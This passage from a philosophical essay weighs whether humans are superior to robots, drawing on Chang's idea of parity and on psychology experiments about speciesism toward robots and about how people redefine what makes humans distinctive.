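A comparison must specify the respect in which things are being compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that the statement "Mozart was better than Michelangelo" is incomplete, because it could refer to chess, spelling or creativity. The respect may be broad, such as everything that makes a career good. "Humans are superior to robots" is also incomplete unless someone specifies in what respect.

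Even when people agree on the respect in which to compare robots and humans, it may be that neither is ahead. Chang imagines someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. If the coffee and the first tea were exactly equal, anything better than that tea would also be better than the coffee. So they are not equal, even though neither is better. Chang calls such things "on a par". In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, she argues that "better", "worse" and "equal" may cover every case for lengths and weights, but not for values.

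To answer the objection that the coffee and the tea cannot be compared, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two can be compared. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparison impossible. If so, Mozart can also be compared with the sculptor just before Talentlessi, and so on back to Michelangelo.

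Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, thinks Chang's argument seems to work only because "comparable with" is vague, much as one can seem to prove that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) suggests that Chang assumes what she needs to prove when she says that small changes cannot make a comparison impossible.

Another account of such cases comes from the philosopher John Broome, whose view is described in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2023). He thinks it can be indeterminate which of two things is better. On this view, some churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less impressive, but for those in between there is no definite answer. Others think there is always an answer, but people may be unable to find it. It matters little to the dispute about robots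 who is right, because on all these views there are cases in which no one is entitled to claim that either humans or robots are ahead.

### Why robots cannot claim victory either

Suppose a care robot lifts patients more safely than a nurse and never gets tired, but the nurse is better company, and the two are on a par as carers. If engineers improve the robot's grip a little, it becomes a better carer than it was, but not necessarily better than the nurse. Even if the improvement doesn't put the robot ahead, that doesn't make the nurse superior.

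This also affects dominance. To dominate people, a robot has to be at least as good as they are at everything and better at something. If things can be on a par, being worse at nothing and better at something is not enough. A robot that is on a par with people at comforting is not worse than they are at it, but it is not at least as good either.

The relaxed condition leads to absurd results, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues a similar principle does in ethics. Suppose three care robots cook, joke and comfort patients in different styles. Style A+ is slightly better than style A, and style B is on a par with both.

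| | Cooking | Joking | Comforting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Robot 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Robot 3 | B | A | A+ |

Robot 1 cooks better than Robot 2 and is not worse at joking or comforting, so by the relaxed condition it is better overall. Robot 2 jokes better than Robot 3 and is not worse at the rest, so it is better than Robot 3. But Robot 3 comforts patients better than Robot 1 and is not worse at the rest, so it is better than Robot 1. Each robot would then be better than the next in a circle, which is impossible.

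To claim complete victory for robots, enthusiasts therefore have to show that robots are at least as good as humans at comforting people. Wins on measured tasks are not enough, even if nobody has shown that robots are worse at comforting.

But the deadlock need not last. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that when two things are on a par, a large improvement in one can make it better than the other, even though a small one does not. A robot that almost never dropped anyone and was also excellent company might clearly be a better carer than the nurse, just as Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi. The lack of a unit for measuring care therefore does not guarantee that humans will always be better at it.

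Chang's theory also suggests a new trait that may be unique to humans. She thinks that when two options are on a par, such as life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist, people can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots cannot do this. But a robot could choose the clarinet at random and practise for forty years. Human commitment is an advantage in ability only if it leads to better playing, which audiences will hear, though it may still matter to the clarinettist if it does not.

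### Traits that only robots might have

If humans can have an important trait that nobody can measure, so can robots. A robot that moved its program between several bodies might have a kind of experience or understanding that people have no word for. Its defenders could then use the same argument that people use for human superiority, saying that this trait is beyond measurement, that humans will always lack it, and that it makes robots superior.

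The natural reply rests on a real difference in evidence. People know their own inner lives at first hand, so they have excellent evidence that humans feel joy, but they have no evidence that robots have any such hidden trait.

But people can know that they have a trait without knowing whether others have something comparable. People do not know what it is like for a bat to navigate by sonar, and they could not have discovered sonar by examining their own feelings. A robot built quite unlike a person could be even harder to understand. Warwick expected machines to win because they would be different from humans.

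Robots may never have such traits, but the possibility that they will weakens the ambitious conclusion that humans are superior overall, because nobody could weigh an unmeasurable human trait against an unknown robotic one. It does not affect the modest conclusion that robots will not be better in every respect if humans have even one valuable trait that robots will always lack.

### Wanting humans to be superior

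People may believe in human superiority because they want it to be true. Turing used the name "Heads in the Sand" for the objection that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He thought that almost everyone who considers the subject feels this to some extent, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking so highly. He did not consider the objection substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

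In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental evidence about such motives. They asked how people would treat robots that looked and behaved exactly like humans, and predicted that people would deny them human traits in order to favour their own species.

In a preliminary study, 98 people rated eight traits from 0 (very intangible) to 100 (very tangible). They rated five as clearly more intangible than tangible: consciousness, soul, empathy, the ability to experience meaning, and the ability to contemplate one's own existence and well-being. De Freitas and colleagues call the other three (growing over time, understanding that one is being harmed, and understanding wear and tear in one's own body) "moderately intangible", although their average ratings were on the tangible side of the scale.

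Six experiments followed. The table gives average ratings out of 10, except in the sixth experiment, where they are out of 100. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | People | What differed | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Whether a photograph of a person carried the label "human" or "robot" | Comfort: human 7.01, robot 5.67 (0.54 SD) |
| 2 | 301 | The same, for a pharmacy employee | Consciousness and soul: human 8.60, robot 1.68 (2.95 SD). Comfort: 9.11 and 5.35 (1.52 SD) |
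| 3 | 201 | The same, for a health shop employee | Four intangible traits: human 7.01, robot 1.72 (2.17 SD). Service: 6.83 and 5.27 (0.69 SD) |
| 4 | 200 | Whether a professor argued that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not | Comfort in a shop with a robot: 5.11 after "could", 3.88 after "could not" |
| 5 | 610 | Whether people believed an employee was human, a robot, or first one and then the other | Service: human 6.44, robot 5.67 (0.30 SD), robot revealed later 5.53 (0.36 SD) |
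| 6 | 519 | Whether robots died from work in radioactive mines | Understanding of harm: 40 with mine work, 47 without (0.25 SD). Moral concern: 35 and 51 (0.57 SD) |

In the first two experiments, some participants saw one of today's robots instead, and they were even less comfortable with it. People therefore prefer a robot that looks perfectly human to one that nearly does, but they prefer a human to both.

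In the second and third experiments, people differed greatly in the traits they attributed to humans and to robots. These differences need not come from prejudice. Someone who learns that a robot looks, moves and talks like a person has not learned that it has a soul. Philosophers with no wish to favour their species also doubt that behaviour is enough for consciousness. De Freitas and colleagues treat the low ratings as a failure to judge robots rationally, which assumes an answer to a question philosophers still debate.

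The fourth experiment suggests that people do respond to arguments. Those who heard the professor say that robots could have conscious minds rated that possibility 6.36 out of 10, compared with 3.02 in the other group. They were also more interested in having a robot as a companion, although they saw robots as a greater threat to the line between humans and machines. If people denied that robots could be conscious only because it suited them, one video would probably not change so many answers.

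Two days before the fifth experiment, participants answered survey questions such as whether robots will always count for less than humans morally. The gap in ratings between the human and the robot appeared only among the 65% who scored higher on this scale, which fits speciesism. However, participants who first took the robot for a human and then learned the truth gave lower ratings whatever their earlier answers. They may simply have disliked being deceived.

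The sixth experiment provides the best evidence of a motive. All participants read that the robots were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Those who also read that the robots would die in radioactive mines thought them less able to understand harm, and cared less about what happened to them, than participants who read nothing about death. A third group read that the robots would eventually die of ordinary wear and answered about the same as the group that read nothing about death, so the mention of death alone did not cause the difference.

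De Freitas and colleagues propose that people feel uncomfortable about using a humanlike robot in this way, and reduce the discomfort by deciding that it understands less. People seem to do the same with animals they eat. Another possible explanation is that a company designing robots to be destroyed in mines would have good reason to leave out the ability to understand harm. The difference in that rating was also small, at seven points out of 100.

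All six experiments used pictures, videos or descriptions, because no such robots exist, and most were set in shops or other businesses. Only the last two were preregistered. None of the six tested whether people deny robots intangible traits more than tangible ones, so they do not show that people fall back on traits that cannot be measured. In the sixth experiment, people denied robots an ability that they had mostly classed as tangible.

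### Revising what makes us human

The reaction to AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, led to a more direct test of that retreat. The psychologist Erik Santoro recalls that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*). With Benoît Monin of Stanford, he listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large gap on the other ten.

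About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin found the same pattern in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total. In one of them, just mentioning that AI was improving produced this pattern.

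They had also expected people to downgrade the abilities that AI shares, but people who read about AI still considered logic as essential as before. The result therefore looks less like simply moving the goalposts, because people gave more weight to the remaining traits without giving less to the ones machines had acquired.

Part of the change may be reasonable. Someone who has just read about Paris and is then asked what is essential to London may mention the Thames before the restaurants, because the question now seems to be about what sets London apart. Participants may have understood "essential to being human" the same way. They also rated what is essential, not what makes humans superior, and did so before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day still react like this.

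Machines make people defend humanity in some studies but not in others. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less and considered it less creative when they believed that AI had made it. But PsyPost describes research in which participants saw people as less human after watching an emotional, dancing robot. When the robot supposedly also had infrared and X-ray vision, they saw people as more human. A robot that is plainly different may be easier to contrast with people than one that is nearly the same.

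### Where a belief comes from

A belief held for bad reasons can still be true. A mother may believe that her son did not steal a bicycle only because she loves him, and he may still be innocent. To find out, the police have to look for the bicycle rather than examine her motives. Likewise, humans may have something that robots lack, even if people believe this only because they want it to be true.

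People on both sides also have motives for their beliefs. Braga and Logan say they sensed the singularity was wrong the moment they heard of it, and they suggest that believers and sceptics have different emotional needs. They note that many believers are AI specialists, who have an interest in exaggerating what their field can do. Some believers hope to live forever by copying their minds into computers, and others sell robots. If motives were enough to refute a belief, they would refute the forecast as well as the objections to it.

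People's motives for holding a belief affect how much weight others should give it. Suppose that 90% of people would believe in human superiority if it were true, and 60% would believe in it even if it were false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in it and learns that a randomly chosen stranger believes in it should become only 60% confident (0.45 / 0.75). If wishful thinking would lead 90% of people to believe in it either way, the stranger's belief is no evidence for it, and finding more believers with the same wish adds none.
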